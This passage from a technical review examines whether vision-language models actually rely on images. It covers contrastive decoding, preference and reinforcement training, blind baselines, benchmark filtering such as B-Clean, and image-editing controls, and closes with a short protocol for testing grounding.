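The plausibility rule accounts for other gains. Many papers compared contrastive decoding with sampling, in which the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer "yes" about one time in eleven. The rule discards "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. The model then always gives its most probable answer, as it would with greedy decoding.

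Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain over sampling to this rule. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B support this claim on a difficult subset, where the rule alone gained 1.2 points and VCD gained 1.3. On an easier subset, the rule gained 1.6 points and VCD gained 2.8, so something else contributed, possibly the shift towards "yes".

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the subtraction in contrastive decoding affects individual questions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. When LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes", VCD increased the lead of "yes" over "no" by an average of 3.60 when the object was in the image and 3.32 when it was not. VCD increased this lead for 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers. Adding the same constant to the lead on every question scored 86.9% on POPE, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat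 VCD, ICD and SID.

For captions, they replaced VCD's adjustments with random numbers of similar size and kept the plausibility rule.

| Decoding method, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions that mention an absent object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% |
| VCD | 57.2% |
| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4% |
| Plausibility rule with random numbers | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

#### Contrasts that favour the right object

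VCD also does badly in Chen and colleagues' test, but some other contrastive methods do well. The test asks which of five objects are in a photograph, so a preference for "yes" cannot raise the score, and it measures the adjustments before the plausibility rule applies. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 photographs. AvisC builds its contrast from the attention that image tokens receive.

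| Method | Adjustment favours the true object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Strengthening the correction helped the two methods whose adjustments were nearly always in the right direction and hurt the other two. But a method's reliability can depend on the model. On InstructBLIP-13B, ICD favoured the true object on only 5.6% of the questions, while AvisC still did so on 92.0%. Both models date from 2023 and the photographs are ordinary, so the result may not extend to current models or to pictures that contradict the language prior.

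Ma and colleagues tested VCD on such pictures with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions the model got wrong without the image, VCD raised accuracy with the image from 51.3% to 55.5%. But the answer the model gives without the image is always wrong on these questions, so lowering that answer's score helps even if the model uses the image no better, as on VQA-CP. Telling the model to focus on the image raised accuracy to 53.0%, while asking it to reason step by step lowered accuracy to 43.1%.

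### Preferences that can be learned from text

Developers also train models on pairs of answers, one of which an evaluator preferred. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward of an answer depends on how much training has changed its probability:

reward = β × log (probability now ÷ probability before training)

Training lowers −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected one), where σ is the sigmoid function, as in RUBi. Although the evaluator saw the image, the model may be able to lower this loss without using it. For example, if the preferred answer describes a yellow banana and the rejected one a purple banana, the model could guess which is better from the wording alone.

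Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024, *mDPO*) deleted every image from 10,000 preference examples to test whether preference training works through the image. After training on the text alone, Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored about as well on a hallucination benchmark as it did after training with the images, or slightly better.

Their own method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image differs. It pairs the preferred answer with the original image and with a random crop of less than 20% of it, and lowers

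−log σ(reward with the original image − reward with the crop)

If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the difference is zero and this loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69. Training can reduce the loss only by making the answer's probability depend more on the image. Another term keeps the probability of the preferred answer from falling.

| Bunny, 3 billion parameters | Before | DPO | mDPO | mDPO without the image comparison |
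|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 | 2.36 |
| Responses with invented objects | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% | 40.3% |

Most of the gain disappears without the image comparison, which is good evidence that the comparison causes the gain. On questions with a false premise about the image, the score rose from 0.83 to 4.17, compared with 1.50 for DPO.

This doesn't prove that the answers depend on the right part of the image. A model could lower the loss by recognising that a picture is a crop and becoming less willing to describe anything in it. On another benchmark, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects present, down from 75.6%, so it invented fewer objects partly by saying less. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, though, the share of present objects mentioned rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, while the share of responses with invented objects fell from 54.7% to 35.7%.

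### Reinforcement learning with and without images

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In GRPO, a common version, training then adjusts the model according to

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

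If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A correct answer gets the same advantage whether the model read it from a diagram or guessed it from the text.

Improvements on visual benchmarks can come from better reasoning about text. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, reinforcement learning on text alone raised the score on a visual version of MMMU-Pro by 12 points, to 52.1%. Training with useless images can also raise scores. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on corrupted images improved results on both training and test questions. In experiments that replaced the images with plain black or white ones, *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports 65.4% on MathVista, compared with 61.9% with the real images.

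*SeePhys Pro* (2026) suggests that a model trained on black images can still learn regularities in the wording, formulas and typical answers of a large set of physics problems, even though a single problem may be impossible to solve without its diagram. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the text. Real images still gave clearly better results for one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on visually demanding physics problems.

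*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) found that models trained without visual information still achieved about half of the usual gain at 3 billion parameters, and nearly four fifths at 7 billion, when tested with real images.

The same study then designed a task that requires the image. The question is the same for every scene and never names the target, so the model has to find it in the picture. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary rewards for correctness and format raised its success rate at finding the target from 42.5% to 87.5%, on scenes more crowded than those it had trained on. Replacing the test images with gray ones reduced the success rate to zero. Training on gray images produced almost none of the gain in any of four runs, even when the model was tested on real images.

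Ordinary rewards can therefore improve the use of images if the text does not reveal the answer. When the researchers gave each training image a caption containing the answer, the gain fell by nearly two thirds, although the images and rewards were the same. Some developers also include questions that cannot be answered from the image. The training data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) contains a small set of mismatched images and questions, which teach the model to decline to answer when there is not enough visual evidence.

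#### Rewarding dependence on the image

Another option is to reward use of the image directly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, start from the idea that an answer based on an image should become less probable when the image is mostly hidden. Their method, PAPO, hides a large part of each training image, for example 60% of its patches, and adds this term to the objective:

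γ × D(answer probabilities with the full image, answer probabilities with the masked image)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and γ sets the weight of the term. Training increases D along with the reward for correct answers.

Because D has no upper limit, a model can keep increasing it without improving its answers, and its performance eventually collapses. In such runs the model's outputs became increasingly random, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for randomness.

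Reported average improvements over standard training range from 4.4% to 17.5%, relative to the original scores. The 17.5% figure comes from a comparison in which the standard model's training collapsed. In a more typical comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over nine tests rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. About three fifths of that gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The average gain on the other eight was 1.3 percentage points.

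For PAPO, masking random patches also worked better than masking the most prominent objects. If PAPO taught models to rely on the objects that matter, hiding those objects should have worked at least as well. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controls on HINT and SCR, because a random mask that covers 60% of an image will usually hide much of every object.

### Solved examples in the prompt

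In a study by Wang and colleagues, solved examples in the prompt helped Qwen3-VL 235B mainly on altered images. The study used five tasks: counting animals' legs, naming animals' colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging the direction of objects, and judging their relative position. The examples came from the same task as the question. Where possible, the examples included each answer equally often and mixed ordinary images with altered ones, so a model could not do well by copying the most frequent answer.

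Other models also improved on ordinary and altered images combined, Qwen3.5 27B from 44.1% to 74.5% and Gemma-4 31B from 75.2% to 86.6%. Vo and colleagues had found that showing models five-legged pumas did not help. Wang and colleagues attribute this to using too few examples, with too little variety in their answers.

Examples that only taught the 235B model to avoid the usual answer would not explain its gain of 18.9 points on colours. A guess among the other five options is right one time in five, so guessing could produce that gain only if the model had started with nearly every altered image wrong. The evidence that the model uses the image is weaker for direction, where it gained 39.8 points. Every altered image in that task shows an object facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do, so a model that learned to guess "up" or "down" would be right on half the altered images.

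The researchers also tested whether recognising the animal causes the counting errors. They used a decoding tool to find the image tokens associated with words such as "peacock", then blocked those tokens while the model answered, without giving it any examples. Counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 for Gemma-4 31B. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less.

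Shuffling the labels in the examples barely changed small models' results, so these models were hardly using the content of the examples. Examples did not reliably help Qwen3-VL count 8 to 16 simple shapes, a task with no misleading prior. Examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has.

### Cropping and zooming

Image tools let a model request an enlarged part of a picture, which the system adds to the context as a new image. This can help with small objects. In a picture cut into patches 16 pixels wide, an object 32 pixels across covers four patches. Enlarged to eight times its width and height, it covers 256. But enlargement recovers detail only if the original file is sharper than the version the model first received.

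Tools probably help less when the object is already clear. Cropping and zooming helped o4-mini little on Vo and colleagues' questions, and sharpening a clear object did not help in Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments.

A model that uses a tool may not base its answer on what the tool returns. A crop often arrives after the model has begun to reason, and an earlier section described a model that mostly kept to its existing reasoning when researchers replaced the image partway through. A model that has already written "four legs" may likewise keep to that count after it receives a crop. One could test this by returning a crop that shows something different and checking whether the answer changes.

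### What the corrections cost on ordinary images

Training can reduce prior override substantially, but it can also damage what a model already does well. Ma and colleagues compared three training methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. Post-hoc penalises answers that the model would also give for an empty image. NaPO is a form of preference training that favours answers based on the image over answers based on the prior. Their own method, MAPS, uses no images at all:

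1. Ask the model multiple-choice questions without images, and keep those where it gives one answer a probability above 90%.
2. Have another model write 20 true sentences about exceptions to each of these beliefs. For bananas, one might describe a red variety.
3. Fine-tune the model on the sentences.

| Training method | Conflict items | MMMU-Pro | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 55.9% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
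| Post-hoc | 61.9% | 41.9% | 56.2% | 53.1% |
| NaPO | 57.3% | 49.5% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| MAPS | 59.0% | 56.8% | 69.3% | 71.7% |

Post-hoc gained the most on conflict items but lost 14 to 18 points on the three general benchmarks. MAPS gained almost as much with little loss. It trained the model only on text, so it cannot have directly improved the model's vision. Without the image, the model answered 147 of the 4,500 conflict items correctly before training and 154 after, so it did not simply memorise unusual answers. Training most likely weakened the model's language priors, which gave the image more influence. When the researchers also included beliefs held with only 50% confidence, accuracy rose slightly further on conflict items, to 60.9%, but fell to 50.9% on MMMU-Pro.

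The table compares the main corrections.

| Correction | Evidence that the gain comes from the image | Effect on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | Poor: a constant or random numbers do better | With greedy decoding, captions with invented objects rose from 21.6% to 25.4% |
| AvisC | Fairly good, but only on older models | Accuracy rose by 12 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| mDPO | Good: most of the gain needs the image comparison | Bunny mentioned fewer of the objects present |
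| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | Good only if the task requires the image | Long training can weaken grounding while benchmark gains remain |
| PAPO | Limited: much of the gain is on one counting test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 1.3 points on one of nine tests |
| Solved examples | Good for large models | Counting accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points in the two largest Qwen3-VL models |
| MAPS | Indirect: the gain is not from memorised answers | Changes of less than 2 points |

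Solved examples also take up context and slow the model down, since each one contains an image. The drop in counting accuracy they cause may be hard to avoid. Where possible, half of the examples show altered animals, which can lead the model to assign such animals a higher probability. It will then give too much weight to a miscount of an ordinary dog's legs.

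## How to measure whether an answer depends on the image

A model's accuracy on a visual benchmark counts correct answers that it read from the images, inferred from the questions or guessed. To separate these, researchers change one part of the input and see whether the answers change. The easiest change is to leave out the image.

### Removing the image without announcing it

GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image was missing, so an announced blind baseline can come out too low. *MIRAGE* therefore sends the same question with no image and no warning, then divides the two accuracies:

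mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Across six benchmarks, four frontier models from 2025 had average ratios of 0.7 to 0.8 between their scores without images and their scores with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical exam questions, GPT-5.1 scored 43.85% without the images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 0.67.

This overstates how much the text reveals, because random guessing among five options already scores 20%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives

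(43.85 − 20) ÷ (65.5 − 20) = 0.52

The same correction for all three models with published counts on this benchmark:

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Correcting for random guessing matters more when questions have fewer answer options. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.63, even though it gets no useful information from the text. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions.

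*MIRAGE* also states that in every case the models' blind accuracy exceeded what they gained from the images. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro seem to contradict this. On MedXpertQA-MM, the model scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points with the images. If we subtract chance accuracy from the blind score, the images contributed more than twice as much as the text.

A blind score also depends on how a model responds without the relevant image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight open-weight systems on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Without an X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present. When the researchers substituted random noise or a photograph of a cat, three of the multimodal models gave only "no" answers to these questions, so their blind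 accuracy was the share of questions for which "no" was correct. Refusals should be counted separately because they also affect the blind score.

Prompt wording can also affect blind accuracy. The prompts in *MIRAGE* named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on the two benchmarks where the researchers tested the effect. The model may have learned patterns in those datasets during training.

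Even a carefully measured average can hide the image's effect on individual questions. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 2,579 questions with images from Japanese licensing exams for health professions, then repeated the questions without the images. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, scored only 0.3 points higher with the images. But it answered 8.3% of the questions correctly only with the image and 8.0% only without it, so removing the image changed whether its answer was correct on about one question in six.

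These changes may not be caused by the image. A model that guesses at random among five options on each run would be right only on the first run for 16% of questions, and only on the second run for another 16%. Running the same condition twice would show how many outcomes change by chance. Xun and colleagues also suspect that the medical models were mostly following text, since those models scored at chance level when the answer options were images.

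The commercial models in the study clearly used images, but much more on some exams than on others. Removing the images lowered their scores by 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. The physicians' questions tend to describe the patient in words, while the nurses' questions refer to charts whose contents the text doesn't repeat. The 39.8-point figure is imprecise because, judging from the reported scores, only 36 of the nurses' questions had images. Even so, a single mirage score for "medicine" would be misleading.

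Questions that a model answers correctly both with and without the image remain ambiguous. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone does not show whether the model ignored an image it was given.

### Training a model on the text alone

Testing an existing model without the images shows what it can already infer from the questions. A model trained on similar questions may be able to infer much more.

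*MIRAGE* showed this with ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the public training questions, without the images. On held-out test questions, it outscored every frontier multimodal model they compared and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

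The text-only model had learned little besides the patterns in how ReXVQA's questions are written, and the radiologists had not studied those patterns, so comparing their scores is not a fair test of reading X-rays. Still, the result makes a high score on ReXVQA poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, at least if the model could have trained on similar questions. It doesn't show whether the frontier models got their scores this way.

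Many benchmarks have no training set to run this test on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose using the test set itself:

1. Split the test questions into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model on the questions and answers of four parts.
3. Score it on the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
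4. Compare the average with the same model's score before fine-tuning.

The comparison in the last step separates general knowledge from patterns specific to the benchmark. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, which never received an image.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth, position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
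| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMStar (filtered to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate many questions from templates, which leaves strong patterns in the answers. Over half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 questions that offer it.

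MMMU has almost no patterns that a model could learn by training on the test set, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Models seem to answer these questions from what they already know, so training on the test set would not have revealed the problem. The ordinary blind test, which skips this training, can miss patterns that a model would learn from the test set. Blind scores were nearly the same on MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), but fine-tuning added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

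A small gain does not prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since a stronger text model might find more. Brown and colleagues also note that no test of this kind can detect shortcuts that involve the image, such as answering "tennis" because there is a racket in the picture.

### Deleting questions that models can answer blind

Questions that blind tests flag as suspicious can be deleted from a benchmark. MMStar excludes questions that language models answered correctly without the image, and its final set was then picked by hand. MMMU-Pro starts from MMMU and leaves out the questions that text-only models could answer.

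Filtering out questions that models can answer without the image has only partly worked. According to *NaturalBench* (2024), the answer to MMStar's yes/no questions is "yes" three times as often as "no", and "white" or "black" is up to ten times as likely to be the answer as a colour like purple. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without images. Filtering removes only the questions that the models used for it could guess, and later models can guess more.

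*MIRAGE* proposes B-Clean, which repeats the filtering for each set of models being compared. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean deletes every question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images. An optional extra step also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but the published results don't use this step.

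| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

*MIRAGE* warns that the high deletion rates do not necessarily mean that three quarters of these questions can be answered without the image, or that most of the models' apparent ability on MicroVQA was guesswork. It also warns that the new scores are not absolute measures. Simple arithmetic suggests two further problems, which are inferences from how the procedure works, not published findings about B-Clean.

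One is luck. Suppose a question is purely visual, so that a model without the image can only pick one of five options at random. With three models guessing independently, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

If models guessed independently, B-Clean would therefore delete about 49% of purely visual questions through luck. It deleted 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM, almost exactly the share it would delete from a benchmark in which half the questions were purely visual and half were answerable from the text (0.5 × 49% + 50% = 74.5%). Real models share many priors and so tend to make the same guesses, which lowers the loss from luck towards 20%. But the loss grows with every model added, and ten independent guessers would delete 89% of the purely visual questions.

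The other problem is that the remaining questions have answers that contradict the priors of the models used for filtering. B-Clean keeps a question only if every model's blind answer was wrong, so one of these models scores zero if it repeats its blind answers, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. If it avoids its blind answer and picks at random among the other four, it scores 25% on average without using the image. VQA-CP similarly rewarded methods that avoided the usual answer.

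How much this matters depends on the comparison. Suppose a model used in the filtering reads the image correctly on half of the purely visual questions and falls back on its prior for the rest. It scores 60% on the full set, because some of its guesses are right, and 50% on the filtered set, which is arguably the better figure. But the filtered set puts it at a disadvantage against a model that wasn't used in the filtering. The second model has different priors, so it will sometimes guess correctly on the remaining questions, which the first model cannot do.

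The MicroVQA results are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 37 of the 240 questions that remained after filtering, fewer than the 48 expected from random guessing. It may often have repeated the answer it gave without the image. The filter may also have left a higher share of questions that are unusually hard or have a wrong answer key, since it keeps questions that every model fails.

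The changed rankings are also weak evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's new lead over GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro is about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models started only 0.4 points apart. The narrowing of an eight-point gap on MMMU-Pro is more substantial, although selection could have contributed to it.

The closest published test of such a filter used law exams without images. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options from each of 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. Haiku answered each item eight times, with the options in random order, and Ovcharov deleted the items it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without seeing the questions.

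Both effects therefore occur in practice, at least with text. Ovcharov's eight attempts solve the problem of luck, because a random guesser gets five or more right only 2.7% of the time. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) reduces luck differently, deleting a question as blind-solvable only if the average score of several models without images is at least two thirds, so a single lucky model is not enough. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) applies a strict rule like B-Clean's, removing a question if any tested model answers it correctly from a plain white image.

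Any filter also needs to be compared with random deletion, as Brown and colleagues did. They deleted 54% of VSI-Bench using rules that target predictable answers. For a model they had fine-tuned on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they instead deleted the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4, so the improvement came from which questions they removed. On MMMU, where there was little to prune, targeted deletion did no better than random deletion.

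### Scoring two images together

Deleting questions would be unnecessary if guessing could not raise scores. In one unbalanced block of Lotfinia's chest X-ray questions, the finding was present in all 452 cases, so a program that always says "yes" would score 100%. A language model scored 91.8% without the X-rays, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B scored with them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases with the finding and the accuracy on cases without it, partly fixes this because a constant answer scores 50%.

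*NaturalBench* goes further and scores the same question on two images together. Its makers built the benchmark as follows:

1. They looked for pairs of photographs whose captions confused CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Such photographs are usually similar.
2. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs.
3. People answered each question for each photograph, and the makers kept only those on which two people agreed.

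Each group in the benchmark has two photographs and two questions, chosen so that the answer changes with the photograph and with the question. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for both photographs, and credit for the group only if all four answers are right. Random guessing earns credit for 25% of the questions and about 6% of the groups. A model that ignores the image and repeats its answer for both photographs gets no credit. Fine-tuning a text-only GPT-3.5 on half of the benchmark did not lift it above chance on the other half, although the same method had done so on six popular benchmarks.

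The group score can look low even for a model with good vision, because four answers leave more room for error than one. It helps to compare the results with what independent mistakes would produce. If mistakes were independent, a model with 86.1% accuracy on single answers would get both photographs right 0.861² = 74.1% of the time.

| | Single answers | Both photographs right | Expected if mistakes were independent | All four right |
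|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 47.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.6% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 92.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored eight points lower than it would have if its answers to the two photographs were independent, which suggests that it often repeated an answer for both. o3, the strongest model in the comparison, had almost no shortfall. It still made many more mistakes than people did, but few of them seem to come from ignoring the photograph. Newer models have probably improved further.

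The makers also tested whether the photograph had any influence when a model answered wrongly. They shifted each model's threshold for choosing an answer so that it had to answer differently for the two photographs. GPT-4o then answered correctly for both photographs on 94.0% of the questions, up from 65.0%. The photograph had nearly always moved the answer probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to overcome a preference for "yes" or for option B. The adjustment is only a diagnostic, because it relies on knowing that the correct answers differ and raises the chance level to 50%.

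Pairs like these don't show whether a changed answer follows the relevant content. To test this, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's, once with the same finding and once with the opposite finding. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers when the finding changed and 22% when only the patient changed. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%. Measuring only whether a new image changes the answer would have suggested that Mistral used the X-ray, even though its answers hardly followed the finding.

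### Editing the relevant part of the image

Swapped photographs differ in many ways, so a model could still be responding to the background. A more precise test edits only the object the question is about and compares the effect with that of the same edit to an equal area elsewhere in the image. Vankadaru and DuTell used this test to show that the answer depended mainly on the eagle in the pirate picture.

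Researchers could not read the logits of commercial models, so they cropped the images instead. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the answer that matched the image 83–91% of the time when the crop contained the unusual object, and 30–51% of the time when it was a random crop of the same size. These models' answers, too, depended largely on the part of the image that showed the object.

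On the natural photographs of *NaturalBench*, graying the object no longer had a larger effect than graying the rest of the picture, but it still had roughly twice the effect of graying a random region of the same size.

Tests on medical images show how much the result depends on the control. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. As a control, they blacked out a region of equal size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest.

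| | Correct answers that changed, marked region hidden | Correct answers that changed, comparable region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Hiding a corner of the image as the comparison would have made the models look better grounded, because a corner contains little that matters for any question. Hiding it changed only 5.6% of MedGemma's answers.

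The last row shows why a small effect is only weak evidence against grounding. The classifier in that row receives no text except the name of the finding, so its answers must come from the image, yet hiding the marked region changed very few of them. It presumably relied on signs of the disease elsewhere in the X-ray. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologist had marked more than one region for the same finding, and the test hid only one of them. An effect that is larger in the relevant region is still good evidence of grounding.

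The models' confidence could not replace the edit as a test, because the models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in correct answers that did not.

### Measuring each model's own prior

None of these tests shows what a model expected before it saw the image. Most collections of conflict items use one expectation for all models, although models' expectations often differ. Ma and colleagues therefore ask each model for its expectation. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice items based on rare but possible scenes, such as water that seems to flow upwards in a magic show. They chose possible scenes because a model that rejects an impossible picture may be reasoning correctly about the world.

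Each model first answers without the image. The researchers set aside the items it gets right, then ask the rest again with the image. Their "prior adherence rate" is the share of these remaining items on which the model repeats its blind answer.

| Model | Correct with image | Repeats its blind answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
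| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% | 3.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63.0% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.9% | 51.5% | 5.6% |

If the models had misread the images and picked at random among the three wrong options, about a third of their errors would match the blind answer. 87% of GPT-5.5's errors did. That excess is far too large to be chance, but not every match is a prior override, because the blind answer is often the most tempting wrong option for other reasons as well.

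In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models mostly resist their priors better, although the researchers conclude that they do not. Prior adherence fell from 63% in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 37% in the largest, and by about as much in the InternVL3 family. The researchers' conclusion is more accurate for some of their six categories of knowledge. Every model resisted its priors least on scientific and mathematical items.

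For models that reveal their probabilities, the benchmark also measures how far the image moved the model towards the correct answer, whether or not it got there:

visual information gain = ln(odds of the correct answer with the image) − ln(odds without it)

This gain is the logarithm of the factor by which the image multiplies the model's odds for an answer, as in Bayes' rule. If a model gives "green" a probability of 5% without the photograph and 84% with it, the image has multiplied the odds by 100, and the gain is ln 100, or 4.6. If another model goes from 0.1% to 9%, the gain is about the same, but the model still answers "yellow". Accuracy would show only that the second model failed, while the gain shows that it used the image but started from a much stronger prior.

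The correct answers in ViSiP-Bench also usually contradict the models' priors. GPT-5.5 answered only 39 of the 4,500 items correctly without the image, where random guessing would get about 1,125. A model that simply avoided its blind answer would score 33%, so only results well above that level are meaningful. Retraining a model can change its prior. The Post-hoc training method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers without the image from 147 to 385, so anyone testing a correction has to measure the prior again afterwards.

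### Attention and attribution

Attention weights are weak evidence of whether a model uses the image, as the earlier results for HINT and PaliGemma show. They are the easiest part of the network to read, and reading them would be more convenient than running all these variations. But a model may extract something irrelevant from a region it attends to, and later layers may discard what it extracts.

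Increasing attention to the image barely improved accuracy on conflict items in two studies, which suggests that models don't fail for lack of attention. Ma and colleagues amplified the attention that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to all visual tokens, and its accuracy on these items rose from 51.3% to 52.1%. Vankadaru and DuTell steered attention in three models on natural photographs, and accuracy on conflict items stayed essentially the same.

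Attribution methods are meant to measure directly how much each part of the image influences the answer. Gradients, which HINT and SCR used, reflect the effect of hiding a region better than attention does, but they describe only small changes and may not predict how the answer would change if the whole object were different.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, instead divide the credit for a result among the parts of the input. With only two parts, the image's share is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the question. Suppose the probability of "green" is 0 with no input or only the image, 0.05 with only the question and 0.84 with both:

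image = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (0.84 − 0.05) = 0.395

question = ½ × (0.05 − 0) + ½ × (0.84 − 0) = 0.445

The question gets more credit than the image because the model would not have named a colour without it, even though the image is the reason the model said "green" and not "yellow". A large share of the credit for the text therefore does not prove that a model ignored the image. The calculation also requires running the model with parts of its input missing, which raises the same difficulties as a blind baseline.

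These measures are useful for choosing which region to edit. The edit is still needed to find out whether the answer depends on it.

### A short protocol

Someone who wants to know whether a model, or a correction to it, really relies on images could proceed like this:

1. **Test one trained model on both kinds of data.** Run the same weights on ordinary items and on items where the usual answer is wrong. Retraining for each test was one of the habits that hid the flaws in results on VQA-CP.
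2. **Run every item with and without its image.** Leave out the image silently, keep the benchmark's name out of the prompt, count refusals separately and subtract chance. Keep the items that models answer blind, and report them as a group instead of deleting them.
3. **Include a negative control for each claim.** For an edited object, use an equal area in a comparable place. For a filter, delete the same number of items at random. For a training method, scramble the images or the guidance it is supposed to learn from.
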